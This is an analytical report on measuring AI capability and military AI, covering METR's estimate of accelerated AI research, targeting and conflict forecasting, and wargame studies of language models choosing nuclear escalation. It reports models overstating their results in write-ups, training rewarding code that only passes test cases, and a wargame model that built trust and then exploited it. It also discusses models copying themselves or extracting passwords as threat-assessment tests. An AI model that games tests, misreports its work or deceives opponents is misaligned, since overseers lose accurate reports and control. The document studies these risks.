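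Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimate rests mainly on this index. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

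METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

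A small experiment suggests that one generation of models can speed up work on the next. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, so the 1.8-fold speedup may not hold for other research.

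The speed-up has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

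METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models.

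The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. When a measurement is this rough, a company close to a threshold can defend either answer, and an outside assessor should ask for the range as well as the conclusion.

### How long a rating stays valid

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. An estimate of frontier capability made just after one of the Pentagon's annual reviews of Directive 3000.09 could therefore be too low by a factor of ten by the next review.

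Forecasts can go out of date even sooner. In January 2026, Cotra's central guess was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By 5 March she judged the forecast much too conservative, and by November models had reached about a working week. An estimate of a model's horizon could also be off by a factor of 2.3, which equals about four months of progress at the current pace, so even a new rating may be that far out of date.

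Ratings go out of date mainly when they describe the frontier of AI capability rather than a particular model. A model that a navy has locked into a ship's computer keeps its abilities, although better tools may raise its performance. Assessors should therefore date each rating and, as with the proposed autonomy certificates, tie it to a particular model and set of tools.

If testers show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that finding holds for as long as the network's defences stay the same, but a finding that no model can do so may hold only until the next model is released. Threat assessments often rely on negative findings of this kind, which need an expiry date within months.

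### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

Every measure described so far reduces many abilities to a single level, index or number of hours. Critics object that general intelligence is not a single quantity. A model may write software better than most professionals and still misjudge which problems are worth solving. METR calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single figure for a model's general capability could therefore greatly overstate its ability at some military tasks and greatly understate it at others.

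Google DeepMind has moved some way towards this view. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to the levels, proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that a general AI should match, which gives a system a profile instead of a rank. Abilities may also improve at different rates. Epoch AI finds that progress has sped up on several measures since 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

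The objection weakens the case for any overall rating, but threat assessors seldom need one. They can test whether a model can break into a defended network, copy itself to another computer or persuade an administrator to reveal a password. Testers can observe each of these outcomes without defining intelligence. The companies take the same approach in their thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

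Rating each ability separately can still miss dangers. The ratings cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test, and general models can have abilities their developers didn't expect. Separate tests also don't show whether a model can combine its abilities. An agent might find a password in one test and plan a long operation in another, yet lose track of its plan when it has to do both. A better test would put the agent in a realistic copy of a military network, with defenders who respond, and record how far it gets.

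## What prediction from large datasets can and cannot do

Much of the narrow AI in military use is predictive, meaning it estimates an unknown value or label from patterns in past data. The unknown can be a present fact as well as a future one. For example, a program that labels a blurred shape in a photograph as a missile launcher is predicting what a person standing beside the object would see.

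### How a predictive system learns

Suppose an army wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in aerial photographs. Analysts collect 20,000 photographs of vehicles and label each one "launcher" or "other", using ground reports to identify the vehicle. Engineers set 4,000 aside and train a model on the other 16,000.

The model is a mathematical function that turns a photograph into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a launcher. Before training, the estimates are arbitrary. A training program computes a penalty for each photograph, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a photograph of a launcher, an estimate of 0.9 produces a penalty of about 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 produces a penalty of about 2.3. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average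 penalty, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

The estimates reflect whatever distinguished the two groups of training photographs. If most of the launcher photographs were taken in winter and most of the others were not, snow will raise the estimated probability that a photograph shows a launcher.

Someone also has to decide how high an estimate must be to trigger an alarm. Let p be the estimated probability of a launcher, M how bad it would be to miss one, and F how bad a false alarm would be. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is greater than F / (F + M). If an alarm only sends a drone for a closer look, a commander might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 10%. The commander might reverse that ratio for an alarm that triggers a strike, which raises the threshold to 90%. The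 model is the same in both cases, but people have to supply M and F because the photographs contain no information about them.

Finally, the engineers test the model on the 4,000 photographs they set aside, known as held-out data. A model can do very well on its training photographs by memorising them, so only new ones show whether it has learned anything general. Engineers can easily spoil this test by accident. If an aircraft took several pictures of one launcher a few seconds apart, and some end up in the training data and others in the held-out data, the score will be too high. Language models have a similar problem when researchers ask them to "predict" past events that their training text already describes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided it by asking models about the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which came after the models' training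 data ended.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose the finished model scans 10,000 vehicles in a border region, 50 of which are launchers. It catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 | 199 | 246 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 9,751 | 9,754 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only about one in five alarms correctly identifies a launcher. The error rate is low, but other vehicles outnumber launchers 199 to 1, so mistaking even a small share of them for launchers produces many false alarms.

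A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the model as 98% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%, because only 0.5% of the vehicles are launchers. The test data can mislead buyers too. If half the held-out photographs showed launchers, about 98% of the alarms in the test would be right, and an officer who had seen only the test would wrongly expect the same at the border.

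If enemy decoys raise the false-alarm rate to 5%, the model still catches 47 launchers but also flags about 498 other vehicles, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

The army could raise the threshold. If the model then caught 70% of the launchers and flagged 0.1% of the other vehicles, it would produce 35 true alarms and 10 false ones, but miss 15 launchers. A second check is better if its errors are independent of the model's. A check with the original error rates would leave about 45 launchers and 4 other vehicles flagged. But a person who sees the same photograph with the model's label on it is not an independent check, because of automation bias.

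### When the world differs from the data

A held-out test measures how a model performs on data like its training data, but performance can be much worse on other data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 example, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions. When the sensor's angle and the number of missiles in view changed, the program was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence rating was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong", as Military Times reported.

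The confidence rating gave no protection because the same fitted function produced both the rating and the label. The function returns a number for a near-vertical picture even if it has never received one before. Engineers can add a separate check that measures how unusual an input is, but that check needs its own threshold and can also fail.

The same image can come to mean something different. If an enemy starts hiding missiles in ordinary freight lorries, a clear photograph of a lorry no longer shows that the lorry is harmless. A sharper camera would not help, and the army would have to find new evidence and label new examples.

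Like snow and dust, an enemy changes the data a model receives, but does so deliberately and looks for whatever the model handles worst. In their 2020 essay *Artificial Intelligence in War*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay write that the enemy "will go beyond the training set" by inventing tactics that are hard to detect, pursuing unexpected aims or corrupting the data. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate.

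### Target recognition in recent wars

Some of the most concrete combat figures come from Ukraine, and they measure hits rather than recognition. An AI-equipped drone switches from manual to autonomous control for its final approach, when its software analyses live video to identify military equipment (Euromaidan Press, 2026). CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at about 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and finds that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

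That multiple depends heavily on the baseline. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of most units flying small piloted drones at 30% to 50%, and that of new pilots as low as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Quadrupling a rate of 30% would give 120%, so the upper figure can only apply to weaker pilots or heavier jamming than those units faced. The official named jamming as the main problem, which suggests that much of the gain comes from removing the radio link rather than from telling tanks and tractors apart. The official's 80% hit rate for AI-operated drones was a prediction, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones still could not reliably hit moving targets.

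Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times interviewed said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. A high hit rate therefore shows that these drones reach the targets people choose, but it is little evidence of how often the software would choose the right target on its own.

A correct label can also lead to a bad strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in images and video, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press,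 but the US military rejected his claim.

If he was telling the truth, the software correctly recognized a vehicle, and an engineer scoring it that night would have counted the detection as a success. The fatal mistake was to infer that the people inside were hostile.

### Forecasting wars

Conflict forecasting has a better public record than targeting because forecasters publish their predictions in advance, so anyone can compare them with later death counts. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, applies machine learning to data on past violence, economies, climate and political institutions. Each month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead.

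VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to PRIO. This is useful to an aid agency deciding where to store food. But wars tend to continue, so a list copied from the previous year would also get many of the names right. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) calls past conflict the most powerful predictor available.

Forecasters test for this by comparing their models with crude ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, in which a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures. Even sophisticated models failed to anticipate outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, the organisers' benchmark model was ahead of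 all thirteen teams in the next competition.

Precise locations are even harder to predict. Researchers divide the map into cells about 55 kilometres across, and 99% of the monthly death counts for these cells are zero. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only 7 cells had that many. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) likens the forecast to a blurred copy of the previous year's violence.

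A model can forecast well on average and still miss the event that matters most. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared VIEWS with a new model on 13,110 cells from August 2024 to July 2025. VIEWS had an average R² of 0.169 and the new model 0.576, where 1 is a perfect match and values close to 0 mean the forecasts carry almost no information about the outcome. This result favours the new model, but its creators ran the test themselves. For forecasts seven months ahead, both models had a root mean squared error of about 50 deaths per cell, while the new model's error was below 11 at ten of the eleven other forecast lengths. Because this measure squares each error before averaging, a forecast that was wrong by about 5,700 deaths in a single cell could produce an error of 50. One cell on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda had 8,814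 deaths during the year.

In late 2025 PRIO published a list of the ten countries with the highest forecast death tolls for 2026, from Ukraine with 28,300 to Burkina Faso with 1,200. Iran was not on it, and within months it was at war with the United States. The forecast may still have been sound, because the list ranked countries by their average outcome. A 5% chance of 10,000 deaths averages 500, too few for the list. Because averages can hide such risks, Hegre and colleagues want forecasters to publish the whole range of probabilities. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of 2 deaths have the same average, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

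After the war began, the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft released a machine-learning index that it says would have helped clients predict the war. Fortune (2026) dates the release to late May. The developers already knew about the war by then, so this was not a forecast on held-out data, and the index still has to be tested on a future war.

### Prediction and intervention

Even with an accurate forecast, a commander may not know what to do about it. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 supply convoys and gives most of its armed escorts to those on dangerous roads.

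| | Escorted convoys attacked | Unescorted convoys attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous roads | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Safe roads | 1 of 100 (1%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| All roads | 61 of 400 (15%) | 50 of 600 (8%) |

A model given only whether each convoy had an escort would correctly predict more attacks on escorted convoys. A commander who concluded that escorts attract attacks and withdrew them would cause many more attacks, because escorts halve the risk on both kinds of road. If the percentages for each road held, there would be 172 attacks with no convoys escorted and 86 with all of them escorted.

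The model learned from the army's records that a convoy with an escort has a 15% probability of being attacked. Statisticians distinguish this from the probability of an attack if every convoy were given an escort, which is 8.6%. To find the 8.6%, an analyst must either know that commanders chose the escorts according to danger and compare convoys on similar roads, or assign escorts at random. A million more records of the same kind would only make the 15% estimate more precise.

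The same problem affects the evidence on whether AI targeting harms civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon brought Maven's image recognition to Somalia in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

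If civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Maven may have made more strikes possible, but President Trump had also relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before it arrived. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, which is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians.

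### Cheaper prediction and human judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. They reason from economics that when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter too. Similarly, machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so armies will use more of it and need more of what makes it useful, chiefly good data and clear judgment.

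They use "judgment" to mean deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, as the commander did for a miss and a false alarm. Their 2020 essay sorts military work by how much data there is and how easily people can define the judgment in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment defined in advance | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky and can cause targeting errors |
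| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

War tends to move tasks towards the bottom right of the table, because enemies hide and deceive, and because political aims are disputed and change. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data and judgment that an AI-equipped force depends on, for instance by spreading disinformation or presenting it with morally fraught targets. They think this could make wars longer and less decisive, while many other writers expect AI to make wars faster.

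The 2026 strike on the Iranian girls' school supports the point about data. The Decoder, citing American newspaper reports, describes ageing target databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, and faster software could not correct an outdated record.

The argument is weaker as a forecast of what armies will do, because judgment can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving elements of judgment deeper into the system, while people hand over more of the tactical detail. A commander who fixes an alarm threshold makes one judgment that may then apply to thousands of vehicles. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgments people can specify in advance lead to automation and concentrate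 decisions at the top, which would leave fewer people exercising judgment.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment support each other only while judgment is "not too difficult". In complex situations, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible.

AI can now also do some work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to keep or share. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the AI plans would have worked. Someone still had to find the bad ones, which fits the economists' argument, but checking ten plans carefully may take longer than producing them.

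### Harm without an aim

A predictive system can do great harm just by making many mistakes. The US Air Force aims to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. If 2% of those targets were mistakes, it would make 20 wrong strikes every hour. Copies of one model make the same mistake on the same kind of vehicle, and a single decoy design can fool all of them. Human analysts usually make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may notice them.

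People make this worse when they read more into a number than it means. The Air Force program's 90% confidence was worthless from the new angle. In the border example, an officer who hears that the model catches 95% of launchers may think each alarm is 95% likely to be right, when four out of five alarms are false.

Acting on a prediction can also produce data that seem to confirm it. If an army sends its patrols wherever a model forecasts insurgents, the patrols will find and record more insurgents there than in places they never visit. Retraining the model on those records will then raise its forecasts for the same places. This process involves only a fitted function and biased records, though from outside it can look like deliberate hostility by a machine toward a district.

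None of these harms requires the system to have a goal. The launcher model returns a number for each photograph, and that number doesn't depend on what anyone does with it. If an officer ignores an alarm, the model does not look for another way to get the vehicle destroyed. If engineers correct the labels and retrain it, the false alarms fall and the model does not resist the change. The model is therefore a hazard rather than an adversary, and the remedies are better data, independent checks and a limit on how many strikes can follow from one model's output before someone measures its errors.

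## How general reasoning differs from prediction

A predictive system returns an estimate, and someone decides what to do with it. General reasoning is the ability to work out what to do. It adds four abilities to prediction: handling problems the system was not built or trained for, judging what an action would cause, forming and revising plans, and applying skills from one field to another.

Suppose a supply convoy reaches a river and finds the bridge destroyed. A program trained on the records of past convoys can estimate the danger on each road, but none of those convoys drove through the river. An officer who has never faced this problem can still judge from the current and the weight of the trucks whether they could ford it. She can compare the likely results of crossing now with those of waiting for engineers. If the first truck gets stuck, she can change the plan, perhaps using a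 winching method she learned on a farm.

This definition concerns behaviour, not understanding, and it allows for degrees, since a system may plan well in one field and badly in another.

### The argument that military AI is only prediction

Someone who doubts that an AI could seize weapons might argue like this:

1. Military AI is pattern prediction.
2. Prediction involves no goals or plans.
3. Seizing control of weapons requires both goals and plans.
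4. Military AI therefore cannot seize control of weapons.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and for some systems, such as the model that finds missile launchers in photographs, they are.

The premise about what seizing a weapon requires is the soundest of the three. Taking over a defended weapon involves many steps, and the defenders react, so a system is very unlikely to complete them all by accident. But the goal can come from a hostile government's instruction, and human hackers can supply parts of the plan.

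The conclusion also covers only AI that armed forces use. Even if every military system were a simple classifier, an agent in a commercial data centre could still attack a military network.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

The premise that prediction involves no goals or plans seems to apply to language models, because developers first train them to predict text. The model receives part of a document and estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty works as it did for the launcher photographs, and the correct label is the token that actually came next.

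Learning common phrases lowers the penalty for poor predictions only up to a point. A model that has learned only which numbers often follow an equals sign will do badly on "17 × 24 =". There are too many possible multiplication problems to memorise, so a model that carries out some form of multiplication gets a lower penalty. Training on prediction therefore favours any internal procedure that predicts well, and for some texts a good procedure resembles the one the writer used.

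Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. The score can come from people who compare answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a programming problem, and 4 of them pass the tests. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.0625. In one common method, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, which gives each successful attempt a weight of +0.9375 and each failure a weight of −0.0625. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely.

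After this training, the model still produces a probability for each possible next token, but that probability is now the chance that the model will output that token, rather than an estimate of what a person would have written. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the model's output format, just as "types one letter at a time" describes how a person enters an order on a keyboard.

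The reward doesn't specify how to pass the tests. Attempts that break a problem into parts, notice an error and start again may pass more often than others, and training then favours planning. Training can also favour cheating, such as writing code that works only on the test cases. Testers therefore can't tell whether a model can plan just from knowing how developers trained it, and have to give it problems that need a plan.

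Even a model trained only on text can behave as if it had a goal when it runs as an agent and gets feedback, which the launcher model does not. If it predicts what a skilled intruder would type next, and other software runs each command and returns the result, its commands will tend to advance the intruder's goal.

### General-purpose models in the US armed forces

Military AI in the US armed forces is no longer only pattern prediction, as much of the field was when Project Maven began labelling drone video. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. In December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff a special version of Google's Gemini.

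GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). On 31 August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that the site's version of Gemini is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

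Much of the Pentagon's known use of AI tools is office work, such as the report writing described in Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. The department also says the tools can be used for planning. NOTUS asked whether that included military planning, targeting or decisions about using force, and an official did not address those uses (*Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*).

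The department has a separate programme for secret networks. On 1 May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies, which Tom's Hardware lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The companies' models are meant to combine data and help commanders follow events and make decisions.

Anthropic was left out because of its dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions, although Claude had reportedly helped plan attacks in Iran. President Trump gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished doing so for classified work.

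These models have general capabilities, but they have little autonomy or access in most known uses. A chatbot that drafts a report for Congress works with the text staff give it, and a person reads the result.

### Evidence of reasoning in late 2026

Some of the strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where people can check an answer that nobody knew before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the proof, which the company also translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

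The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted the same month. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of values, where 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions with up to three terms each. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof.

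This result is hard to explain as repetition of patterns in text. Computer scientists had built many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated what experts had written would have repeated that assumption.

Clark describes a test of whether a model can cope with a misleading picture of the physical world, which mathematics doesn't measure. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, the results of one heating experiment, and a computer simulation of how heat moves through the material. It can design four more experiments before it has to report the material's properties and the uncertainty in them. In some cases the simulation leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and nobody tells the agent. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in those cases at their default settings.

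General reasoning requires an agent to revise its plans, as it does when it designs an experiment, sees that the result doesn't fit and changes its explanation. The Air Force targeting program that was "confidently wrong" at a new camera angle failed at a similar task because nothing in it checked whether its model of the world was still accurate.

### The sceptics' best case

The best models still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A sceptic can argue that a system that understood a question would still answer it correctly when the wording changed slightly.

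Small error rates also compound in long plans. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and every step must succeed, the plan works only 54% of the time.

AI models are also weak at invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

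Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to improve through experience at a complex board game. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that, by July 2026, the best model had completed only 16.1% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

These results suggest that models do best in areas such as mathematics and code, where their answers could be checked automatically during training. Decisions in war can rarely be checked this way, because a commander may never learn whether a different plan would have worked.

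The case is good evidence against trusting models with important decisions, but weaker evidence that they cannot reason. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Poor visual perception would hamper a battlefield robot much more than an agent that works through text commands on a computer network.

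The calculation about 20-step plans assumes that nobody can recover from an error. Agents can often see that a command failed and revise the plan, unless the failure has alerted a defender.

Low scores can also come from the test's software. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the official software for ARC, a test built around unfamiliar puzzles, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The original score had therefore understated what the model could do.

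The failures are also becoming less common. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% about nine months later. Progress on Epoch AI's invention test is harder to measure, because the two newer models that did better on it already knew of the human method.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. An analyst assessing a hostile agent needs to know the best it can do, but a commander who relies on a model needs to know how badly it can perform. The 86% figure is therefore compatible with the mathematical proofs.

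### Crisis simulations

Wargames test planning against an opponent, which no exam does. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model control all eight simulated countries in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models 10 times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games.

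GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, nuclear actions made up 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them about 7% of the time. Its output explaining one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison shows how much training after the text-prediction stage can change a model's behaviour.

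*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who responded in 48 teams to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The study then ran 80 simulated games for each model and setup. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

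Not all the differences made war more likely. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that these models were poor stand-ins for particular people. All of the models are now several generations old.

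*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two were lesser moves by GPT-5.2 that the game's random accidents escalated. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions or surrender.

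GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes when it faced defeat. Payne suggests that RLHF gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which deadlines could overcome, but adds that outsiders can't prove this.

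League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation than Payne did. Their models also led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, but set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models launched no nuclear attacks, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical weapons. They did so only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

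Wording can matter as much as goals. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. Each model advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, and its instructions said the leadership expected to win. Five models launched in most runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a scenario where its side was already winning, launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%.

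The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds military AI for the US government. Eight models answered each multiple-choice question five times, giving 380,560 answers across 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

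| Study | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 games | Nuclear share of actions: 0% to 0.2%, or about 7% for the model without later training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 80 games per setup; 48 human teams | Models matched experts on 9 to 16 of 21 actions |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per condition | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
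| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 answers | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

These rates are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5's 0.2% in Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario is the share of all actions that were nuclear. Each game contained several hundred actions, so this amounts to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. Payne's 95% is the share of games in which either side crossed the nuclear threshold at least once.

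Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. A model therefore has no single escalation rate. The rate depends on the goal, the deadline, the options and the wording, as well as on how each study counts escalation.

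### From simulated play to real decisions

The simulations are good evidence that models can plan against an opponent. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than announced once the conflict became nuclear. Its opponents never adapted to this. A system that builds trust and then exploits it is doing more than labelling patterns, however it works internally.

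Payne's results are weaker evidence about a model's own character. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman", but the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini referred to that reputation when it explained its moves. The models also announced their moves separately from making them, which made bluffing an obvious option. Some of the behaviour was probably the models competently playing a part that the designer had written.

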